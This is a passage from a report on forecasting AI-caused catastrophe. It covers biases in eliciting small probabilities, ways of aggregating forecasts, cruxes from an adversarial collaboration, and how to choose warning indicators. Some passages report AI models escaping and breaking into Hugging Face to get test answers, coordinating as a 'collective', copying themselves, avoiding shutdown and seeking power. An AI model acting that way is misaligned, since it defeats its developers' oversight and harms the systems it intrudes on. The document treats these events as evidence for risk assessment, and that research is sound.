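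Random mistakes also push small estimates upwards. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reviews evidence that people overestimate rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 1. This is partly because someone whose true belief is 0.1% can easily err upwards by a whole percentage point but cannot err downwards by more than 0.1 points.

The format also affects how people read the results. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be clearer than percentages for chances below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. Some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Using a fixed denominator avoids this, so the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 becomes 3,800 in a million, and their estimate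 for 2030 becomes 1 in a million.

### Branches that nobody misses

The question also affects which possibilities forecasters think about. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. Each diagram had four to eight branches, one for each category of fault. People were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out.

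Suppose people who see a full diagram attribute 40% of failures to three of its branches and 10% to "all other problems". People who see the diagram without those three branches should attribute 50% to "all other problems". If they attribute only 20% to it, they have wrongly moved 30 percentage points to the branches they can see.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for this mistake. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure what "all other" covers (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story behind the diagram and separately observed which causes people could think of.

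All three could easily affect a panel on AI risk. A forecaster who receives a list of five routes to catastrophe from a respected institute may assume that it covers the main ones, and assign very little probability to the catch-all for unlisted routes. A reviewer can counter this by saying that the list is incomplete, defining what the catch-all includes, and asking each forecaster to name two or three missing routes before estimating its probability.

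### Unpacking the ways it could happen

In the *Fault Trees* experiment, people also thought a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two separate branches, although this added no new faults. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general account of such effects, called *support theory* (1994). In this theory people judge descriptions of events, and different descriptions of the same event can bring more or less supporting evidence to mind. If s stands for the strength of that support, then

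judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of an event, which is called *unpacking*, usually produces more total support than a general description does. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has 199. The judged probability is then 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. If the questioner instead lists four routes to catastrophe and each gets a support of 1, the answer becomes 4 ÷ 203, or about 2%. Unpacking the other side has the opposite effect. If a list of the safeguards that could prevent a catastrophe doubles the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 398, the answer falls to about 1%.

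Unpacking improves an estimate when it reminds forecasters of a route to catastrophe they had overlooked, such as an AI system that has good goals at first but that nobody can correct later. Using a longer list doesn't by itself make any of these answers correct.

But unpacking can also inflate an estimate without reminding anyone of anything. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes many biases in probability judgment to random noise. In one of its experiments, 35 people estimated the chance of various kinds of weather on a random day in Ireland, including single events such as "cold" and "windy" and combinations such as "cold and windy", "cold or windy" and "cold and not windy". Researchers can then check how well people's judgments of the parts fit their judgments of the whole.

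A simple version of the noise explanation shows what can happen to a very small probability. Suppose people judge a probability by calling many cases to mind, and misread 0.5% of the cases. They then count a few harmless cases as catastrophes, and a few catastrophes as harmless. On average,

judged probability = true probability × 0.995 + (1 − true probability) × 0.005

Now suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is 0.1%, split equally among ten routes that cannot happen together. Someone who judges the catastrophe as a single event will answer 0.6% on average, which is six times too high. Someone who judges the routes one at a time will give each about 0.51%, for a total of 5.1%, which is 51 times too high because the error is added ten times instead of once.

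A reviewer can test whether a list of routes to catastrophe inflates forecasters' estimates by showing half of them a route as one item and the other half the same route split into two. If splitting the route raises the estimate about as much as adding a new one, the list is inflating the answers. It also helps to ask for the overall probability before and after forecasters see the list. Those who raise their estimate should be able to say which route they had not considered and why they now think it plausible.

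Routes can also overlap. An attack with an AI-designed virus could appear on a list under "biological weapons", "misuse by terrorists" and "dangerous capabilities". A forecaster who adds up the three probabilities counts that attack three times.

### A lower threshold

Forecasters can also move from a near-zero estimate to a large one because someone has changed the definition of the event. One example is the expert survey that NDTV reported, published in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds. From a list of 24 risks, each expert gave probabilities only for those they had expertise in, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm over the following five years.

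Besides the million deaths or $100 billion in losses that NDTV mentioned, the highest level, "catastrophic", covered damage to society on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The researchers also asked about a scenario with "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions:

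| Risk | Existing practices | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

In the Delphi study, all 24 risks stayed above 5% even with the precautions. The 2022 tournament's estimates were much lower, with a median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 of 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among experts. But the tournament's definition of a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, 800 times as many as the Delphi study's.

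If the chance of a disaster is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, a 10% chance of a million deaths implies a 0.0125% chance of 800 million. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, the chance of 800 million is 0.35%. Both rules are guesses, but someone could accept the Delphi study's 10% estimate and either of the tournament's medians without contradiction.

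The Delphi threshold also doesn't require any deaths. An AI-related financial loss somewhat smaller than the damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which was about $125 billion, would count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, and that the kinds of harm they placed on the same level may not be equally bad. They also warn against combining the probabilities of the 18 risks to conclude that at least one catastrophe is nearly certain, because the risks overlap and probably depend on one another.

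The format may have raised the numbers too. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give 20 to each, which would put catastrophe at 20%. Anyone using whole points could not give a positive probability below 1%. The experts did distinguish between the risks, so they weren't just splitting the points evenly. But the five-level format could explain part of the difference from the tournament, and so could the study's use of averages, since the tournament's headline figures are medians.

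Changing the deadline as well as the outcome can have an even larger effect. Karger describes a project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 25% chance, and the sceptics gave it 0.1%. The institute also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, including the loss of at least half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. For this question, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. The sceptics mostly thought the danger was further away, but a reviewer who had seen only the 0.1% might have concluded that they thought AI was safe.

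### Combining five forecasts

Someone usually combines the forecasters' answers into a single probability. Suppose five people put the probability of a catastrophe at 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 3% and 20%. The mean is 4.7% and the median, the middle answer, is 0.5%. A third method, the *geometric mean of odds*, multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. Here it gives exactly 0 because one person answered 0.

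Analysts often avoid this by *clipping*, which means replacing every zero with some small positive number. But they have to choose the number, and it can largely determine the result:

| What the analyst does with the zero | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Replaces it with 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Replaces it with 0.0001% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
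| Replaces it with one in a trillion | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Leaves that forecaster out | 5.9% | 1.75% | 1.4% |

The choice of method depends on why the forecasters disagree. The mean is right if each forecaster has a different theory of the world, exactly one theory is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct, because the mean then follows from the ordinary rules of probability. However, the mean depends heavily on the highest answer. The 20% answer accounts for 4 of the 4.7 percentage points, and if it had been 2%, the mean would be 1.1%.

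The geometric mean of odds makes sense if all five are trying to measure the same quantity and their errors are independent and as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. It suits small probabilities better than the arithmetic mean does, since people who disagree about them often disagree by factors of ten or a hundred. But it gives extreme answers full weight, so if one person writes zero, the combined answer is zero no matter how many others said 20%.

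The median does not depend on how far the extreme answers are from the middle, so it is protected from a careless zero or 90%. This makes it a sensible choice when an organiser suspects that some people misunderstood the question. But using it would also mean ignoring the one forecaster who had found a serious danger that the others had missed. If three of the five had written zero, the median would also be zero.

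All three methods can fail even when the forecasters agree. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows why with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. Anyone who sees this should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If two people watched the same toss, their combined answer should still be 2/3. If each watched a different toss of that coin and both saw heads, it should be 4/5, which is higher than either person's own answer. Both people forecast 2/3 in either case, so their forecasts alone can't show which combined answer is right.

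The same thing happens with small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both start at 0.1%, and each finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, so both now say 1%. If they relied on the same report, the combined answer is 1%. If they found independent evidence, the likelihood ratios multiply to 100 and the combined answer is 9.1%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are 1% in both cases. A reviewer therefore has to read the forecasters' reasons to find out what evidence they share.

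Forecasting researchers often *extremise* a group's average, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Satopää and colleagues explain that averages tend to be too close to 50% even when each forecaster is well calibrated. Extremising has improved forecasts of international events. Han and Budescu describe a formula that raises the odds to a power. With a power of 2, a forecast of 1% becomes 0.01%, and a forecast of zero stays at zero.

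Extremising a near-zero estimate of an AI catastrophe is risky. In the example of the two forecasters with separate evidence, it would turn 1% into 0.01% when the right answer was 9.1%. The formula treats any forecast below 50% as evidence against the event, but both forecasters had started at 0.1% and found evidence for the event. Researchers normally choose the power by checking old forecasts against what happened, which they can't do for human extinction because it has never happened.

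### Zeros in the tournament

The tournament's data contain all of these problems. Between 3% and 6% of the answers to four questions about extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, and most of the zeros came from superforecasters:

| Cause of extinction | Answers | Zeros | Zeros from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 161 | 10 | 8 |
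| Natural causes other than disease | 159 | 9 | 6 |

These people probably meant "negligible", but one person might use that word for a probability of one in 10,000 and another for one in a billion, and the data cannot show which each person meant.

This problem doesn't affect the institute's medians, which would stay the same if any tiny number replaced a zero. Some people who reanalysed the data left the zeros out of their averages, while others plotted them as one in a quadrillion because a logarithmic scale cannot show zero.

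Leaving out the zeros for AI makes it possible to compute all the averages, but they still differ. Expressed as a yearly risk from 2023 to 2100, the mean of the remaining answers is 0.12%, the median is 0.013% and the geometric mean is 0.0055%. If the risk stayed at those levels for 78 years, the total would be about 9%, 1% or 0.4%, respectively. Someone could honestly report any of these as the view of the tournament's participants. Even the lowest is slightly too high, because it excludes the people who answered zero, who were the least worried.

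### A procedure for asking again

The following procedure takes about an hour of each forecaster's time.

1. **Define the event.** State the number of deaths or other harm, the deadline and what counts as "caused by AI". Ask about at least one less severe outcome as well, such as a million deaths, so that forecasters who reject only the most extreme outcome can show it.

2. **Ask in two formats.** Have half the forecasters answer first as a percentage and the other half first as a number out of a million, then have everyone answer in the other format without seeing their first answer. Someone who writes 0.2% and later "40 in a million" has given two answers that differ by a factor of 50. Show them both and ask which one they would defend, but keep the originals. If many people differ by that much, the group doesn't have a stable estimate, and the report should give a range.

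3. **Ask for the routes.** After the overall estimate, have the forecasters write down the ways the event could happen before they see anyone else's list. Then give them a common list of routes that do not overlap, together with a list of what could prevent each one, and ask for a probability for each route.

4. **Ask for a catch-all.** Define it as every route not on the list, and have the forecasters suggest a few before they give it a number. Suppose someone put the whole event at 0.1%, but gives three routes 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.02% and the catch-all 0.08%. These add up to 0.25%. The forecaster should then decide whether the list revealed something new or the separate guesses were too high, and write down the reason.

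5. **Follow up every zero.** Ask whether the forecaster thinks the event is logically impossible or merely very unlikely. If it is merely unlikely, ask whether it is more or less likely than 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10,000, and so on until they can't say. If someone refuses to give a number, report the zero separately and show the average with two or more replacements.

6. **Publish every answer.** Leave out the names, but keep each forecaster's answers together with their reasons, and say which answers came from experts. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the range for AI-caused extinction by 2100 in the tournament. Without the seven zeros, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%. A median of about 1% conceals both the people who had dismissed the risk and those who thought it more likely than many ordinary misfortunes,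 and a reviewer needs to hear the reasons of both.

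## Agreeing in advance what evidence would reopen the question

Another argument alone is unlikely to change a forecaster's low estimate much. Four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts. Some readers thought the discussion had been too shallow. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were hearing the arguments about AI-caused extinction for the first time and had a dozen other topics to cover.

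The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with the 22-person project that Karger described, an *adversarial collaboration* in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand what evidence would change their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

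Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material and debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for *cruxes*. A crux is a question whose answer would considerably change someone's probability for a larger question. Here the larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

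The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. These changes were small, and not all of them came from the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

### Why the two groups still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations and found moderate evidence against one of them, that the sceptics and the worried group had misunderstood each other. At the end, everyone listed the best three arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's case closely matched what the other group wrote itself.

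The groups also expected different things to happen by 2030, but this explained little of their disagreement about 2100. The best crux anyone found would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

Their long-term expectations mattered more. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% among the sceptics, 88% among the worried). But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. This is why the two groups gave such similar answers to the thousand-year question Karger described.

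In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, a summary by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called the focus on extinction potentially misleading. Greenblatt thinks extinction may be only a fifth as likely as some extremely bad outcome. But the focus on extinction does not explain all of the disagreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the worried group said 32% and the sceptics 1%.

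The last explanation was that the groups trust different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that many species died out after humans arrived. No single event by 2030 will settle that difference, but people who distrust theory can still name observations that would persuade them, as the sceptics did. The sceptics also cared about the risk. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

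### The strongest cruxes

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. Before considering any of these events, the median sceptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%.

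| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance of the event | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The tournament superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
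| AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |

The METR finding was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairings of a sceptic with a worried participant. It would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but that sceptic gave it only a 1% chance. Most of the expected agreement comes from the case where METR makes no such finding, because the worried group's median estimate would then fall to 22.8%.

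Sceptics with similar estimates of the risk can differ in what evidence would change their minds. One, whom the study calls Blake, put the risk at 0.20% and gave the METR finding a 15% chance, but would go up only to 0.22% if METR reported it. If METR published the finding tomorrow, Blake could reasonably leave the estimate almost unchanged, whereas the median sceptic would have to move to 1%. Without the numbers from 2023, nobody could tell whether a sceptic who barely moved was being consistent or stubborn.

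Among events due by 2030, each group would learn most from a change of mind by people like themselves, with the sceptics learning most if superforecasters became more worried and the worried group if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign that new evidence must have appeared. That is sensible for one person but a poor indicator for a whole panel, because its members could all wait for one another to change their minds first.

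### What has happened since 2023

Most of these questions run until 2030 and are still open. The event in the table that has most clearly happened is the mathematical one. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but they had also agreed that it would be almost no evidence about catastrophe. The worried group's median probability of catastrophe was slightly lower if it happened (20%) than if it did not (23.75%). So a sceptic from the 2023 study who is unmoved by the proof is being consistent with what both groups agreed in advance.

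The METR question is harder to judge, because OpenAI's models did part of what it describes when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) says that OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on the incident, and that OpenAI's investigation found the escaped models had coordinated as a "collective". But the question requires models that can evade deactivation, and OpenAI ended the tests and locked away the main model. The incident alone therefore does not meet the condition, though it should raise forecasters' estimates of the chance that a later model will.

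### How to choose an indicator

An estimate made today already includes everything the forecaster expects to learn, so it has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later:

estimate now = chance of the event × estimate if it happens + chance it does not happen × estimate if it does not

Suppose a sceptic is at 0.12% and believes there is a 10% chance of an event that would raise the estimate to 1%. Then

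0.12% = 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × x

and x is about 0.02%. If the deadline passes without the event, the sceptic has to drop to a sixth of the original estimate. Someone who promises to go up after a warning but plans to stay at 0.12% without one is contradicting themselves. Either the current estimate is too low, or the warning is less likely or less important than they claimed.

The same equation shows which combinations are possible for someone at 0.12%:

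| Chance of the event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.022% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.078% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.020% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.111% |
| 12% | 1% | 0 |
| 20% | 1% | Impossible |

The last row is impossible because 20% of 1% is 0.2%, which is more than the current estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues make the same point about the median sceptic, who estimates the risk at 0.1% and so could not consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%.

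An event people already expect can therefore give little warning. If an event has probability P, learning that it happened can multiply the estimated probability of a larger catastrophe by at most 1 ÷ P. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in its expert panel's survey of May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance by 2050, and the median expert 62%. Learning that such an event had happened at some point before 2050 could thus raise the median superforecaster's estimate of a larger catastrophe by a factor of at most 1.4.

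The event would be more informative if it happened early. Both groups thought that if it happens at all, it has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. For the superforecaster, this puts the overall chance of the event by 2031 at about 17.5%, so seeing it by then could multiply the estimate by up to 5.7. Forecasters therefore need to set a deadline for each indicator as well as describe it.

To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues measured their *value of information*, which is how much uncertainty the answer would remove on average. For a probability p, the uncertainty is

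−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero at 0% or 100% and greatest at 50%. In their example, Alice puts catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case she would go to 28%, and otherwise to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which made it comparable to the worried group's best questions. By the same measure, our sceptic's event with a 10% chance would remove 19%. Very few real questions are that good. When each participant picked their own best one, it removed a median of about 5% for the worried group and 10% for the sceptics.

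The measure gives low scores to questions about events that would be alarming but are very unlikely. AI systems killing people in two separate, growing disasters would raise the median sceptic's estimate thirteenfold, but this question scored poorly because the sceptics gave the event only a 0.25% chance. A low score is a good reason not to spend a research budget on the question, but the event still belongs on a watch list, since writing it down takes almost no effort and nobody would need a research programme to notice it.

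### Building questions backwards from the catastrophe

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for indicators more systematically by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, then named an event, typically by 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The interviewee then imagined that the event had happened and named another by 2050, then another by 2070, giving a new estimate of extinction each time. These answers form a *conditional tree*, a diagram of events in which each branch shows how much more or less likely the final outcome becomes.

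For example, someone might start with a 1% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, raise it to 3% if AI systems take over important government decisions by 2030, and raise it to 10% if people then try and fail to reverse this by 2050. These conditional estimates show which step would change the forecast most, and they give a reviewer something to look for well before 2100.

The institute's staff turned the interviews into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight forecasters judged how much each answer would change their minds. The staff then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

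| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away basic rights or services from many people | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI system that has sought power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| *Best popular question:* success of a project to align highly capable AI | 0.28% |
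| *Popular question:* AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |

The interview questions were also more concrete. The one about rights and services would resolve "yes" if, for instance, AI systems froze the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year or kept 5% of its adults from voting in a national election. Concrete harms made up 20% of the interview topics and 7% of the topics on the websites, which had more questions about the speed of AI progress.

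These results are promising, but the evidence is limited. The ratings came from eight people, who made them partly as snap judgements and gave low probabilities of extinction. By contrast, 13 of the 21 experts interviewed put the probability of AI-caused extinction above 10%. The ratings also measure what forecasters think would change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether the event really makes a catastrophe more likely. The method is also resource-intensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that most users should run shorter interviews and write only one or two questions from each.

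### What forecasters currently expect

The institute's 2026 panel gives a reviewer a ready-made indicator, the speed of AI progress. Its experts considered two scenarios and estimated, for each, the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

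| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but much too low for 2030.

Without assuming either future, the experts gave 0.3% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, that would imply a chance of rapid progress of about 24%, because

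0.76 × 0.08% + 0.24 × 1% ≈ 0.3%

This figure is rough, since progress could also fall between rapid and slow, and medians need not obey the averaging rule exactly. But it lets us work out how far a piece of evidence should move the estimate. If METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before is twice as probable in the rapid future as in the slow one, the chance of rapid progress rises from 24% to 39%, and the estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rises from 0.3% to about 0.44%. By the panel's own reasoning, an expert should respond to METR's finding with a small increase of this kind, rather than jumping to 5% or not moving at all.

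The institute's dashboard now also reports the median forecast of four leading AI models, each of which searches the web and writes a short explanation. On 10 September 2026, the median chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute also asked each model to assume that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, moderately above its median. This raised the estimate for 2030 by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. The panel's factor was much larger, at 12.5, partly because the experts compared two extremes four years away, while the models compared six months of moderately fast progress with their ordinary forecast.

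Leading models now forecast ordinary events about as well as superforecasters, but there is less reason to trust their conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the models the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions and did not seem to fully understand the idea. Leading models can also find the expert panel's published numbers on the web, so a reviewer should not treat a model's forecast as independent of the panel's.

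The published forecasts don't show whether anyone changed their estimates after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. The panel last gave its views on catastrophe in June. Its next survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes, was about the benefits of AI. The automated forecasts began in September, and their estimate of 0.47% may differ from the experts' 0.3% in June simply because it came from AI models.

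The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models repeat their forecasts every week, so the dashboard should be more useful from now on. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, already reports that the estimate for 2050 has fallen from 6% in September to below 5%. This change may mean little, because the median comes from only four models. Harford is more interested in the dashboard's forecasts of smaller losses of life or money, because we can observe those losses and they might tell us something about the larger risks.

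### How an indicator can fail

People can reinterpret an indicator after the fact. In 2023 the participants considered whether developers would disable or destroy an AI system costing at least $10 million after it displayed "power-seeking behavior". The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and said it would raise their estimate to 0.20%. The Hugging Face incident may qualify, because OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and the similar question in McCaslin and colleagues' study lists hacking as a form of power-seeking. But a sceptic could object that the model was trying to get the answers to a test rather than power, or that locking a model away isn't disabling it.

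When the description of an event has two defensible readings, forecasters tend to imagine the one that fits their existing view. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous pictures a system resisting a powerful government, while someone who doesn't pictures a minor incident that only technically qualifies. They can avoid some disputes by agreeing in advance how to classify two or three borderline cases and naming a person outside the group to decide the rest.

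Very precise wording, on the other hand, can exclude relevant events. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them. A sensible reviewer would still want to know about it, so forecasters should re-examine the question after a near miss, even if it doesn't trigger the agreed revision.

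An event can also be evidence of both higher and lower risk. If METR found that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, some worried participants would become less worried, because somebody had caught the danger in time. Strict new AI laws might reduce the risk, but governments might pass them only because something frightening had happened. A forecaster should therefore estimate the risk in a world where the event has occurred, including whatever caused it. That estimate can move in the opposite direction from the event's direct effect on the risk.

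People are not very good at predicting their own reactions. The worried participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because of political attention to AI. On the question about two growing disasters, their median estimate of the risk if those disasters happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour, when individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. It is therefore better to treat an agreed revision as a commitment to look again, starting from the agreed number, than as a formula to apply automatically.

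The most serious failure is for an indicator to appear too late to act on. The most informative question in the conditional-trees study was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050, followed by an ineffectual response. A government that waited for this before preparing would be too late to prevent those deaths. Even *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that opposes governments' use of these forecasts, accepts that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to act. Forecasters can avoid this problem by working out how long the response takes and choosing indicators that would appear early enough. If new safeguards need three years, an indicator that typically appears one year before the harm can show that the estimate was wrong, but it leaves too little time to put the safeguards in place.

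Some disasters might give no warning, and the averaging rule shows how much risk a forecaster has assigned to them. Our sceptic at 0.12% expected a 10% chance of a warning event that would raise the estimate to 1%. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance that the warning occurs and a catastrophe follows, so the sceptic believes that five out of six catastrophes would follow this warning. If only half of them would, the warning should raise the estimate to 0.6%, and its absence should lower it only to 0.067%.

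The same check on the 2023 numbers shows that about nine tenths of the risk the median sceptic accepts lies in futures where 2030 arrives without the study's best warning sign, the METR finding. This sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance and would then put the risk at 1%, which accounts for 0.01 of the 0.10 percentage points. Part of the reason is that the forecast runs to 2100, and there may be plenty of warnings after 2030. A few years without warnings would therefore be a poor reason to stop looking for them.

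Public alarm is usually a bad indicator. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that the statement made headlines. Harford points out that insiders have issued such warnings for years. A reviewer should ask what Hubinger has seen that others have not, and should revise the estimate in response to any such evidence, not to the headlines.

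### Premortems and devil's advocates

Two popular exercises are meant to keep groups from dismissing a danger too easily. In a *premortem*, members imagine that the disaster has already happened and write down how it came about. A *devil's advocate* argues for the view the group has rejected, whether or not they believe it.

The conditional-trees study is the closest thing to a test of premortems on this subject. Its interviewees worked backward from an imagined extinction to its early signs, and they produced much better indicators than the forecasting websites had. We can't attribute all of the improvement to this exercise, since the interviewees were also mostly specialists, had a chance to win $1,000 for a good question, and had professional help with the wording. The study also provides no evidence that the exercise makes probability estimates more accurate. A premortem may well make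 them less accurate, because unpacking a disaster into several routes can inflate people's estimates. Teams should use a premortem to write the watch list, but not change their probability until they have checked whether any of the routes is new to them.

The evidence on devil's advocates is more discouraging. The sceptics in the 2023 study spent eight weeks hearing the opposing case from people who believed it, and could restate it well afterwards, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. An appointed advocate with an hour and no conviction will probably do no better. Appointing one may still help a group find a gap in its stated reason, but it would be more productive to invite someone who really holds a higher estimate and ask, "What should we see in the next two years if you are right?"

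### A written record

A record of a dismissed risk, including the evidence that would reopen the question, should fit on one page. AI companies do something similar when they set capability thresholds for their models, but anyone who dismisses a risk can keep such a record. The reason for dismissing the risk matters as much as its estimated probability, because a later reviewer can check whether the reason still holds even if nobody can check the probability.

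The following record comes from an imaginary national risk office that starts preparing for a danger once its probability reaches 1%. The office took the expert panel's 0.3% and raised it to 0.4% because of METR's finding and the Hugging Face incident. The estimates after each indicator are invented, but each pair averages to 0.4%. If two indicators occur, the office has to make a new estimate, because the same underlying change could have caused both.

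| Item | Entry on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Hypothesis** | AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period ending by 31 December 2030. Permanent loss of control without mass deaths has a separate record. |
| **Probability** | 0.4%. Range among the experts we consulted: 0.01% to 6%. |
| **Decision** | No preparation for now. Keep watching. |
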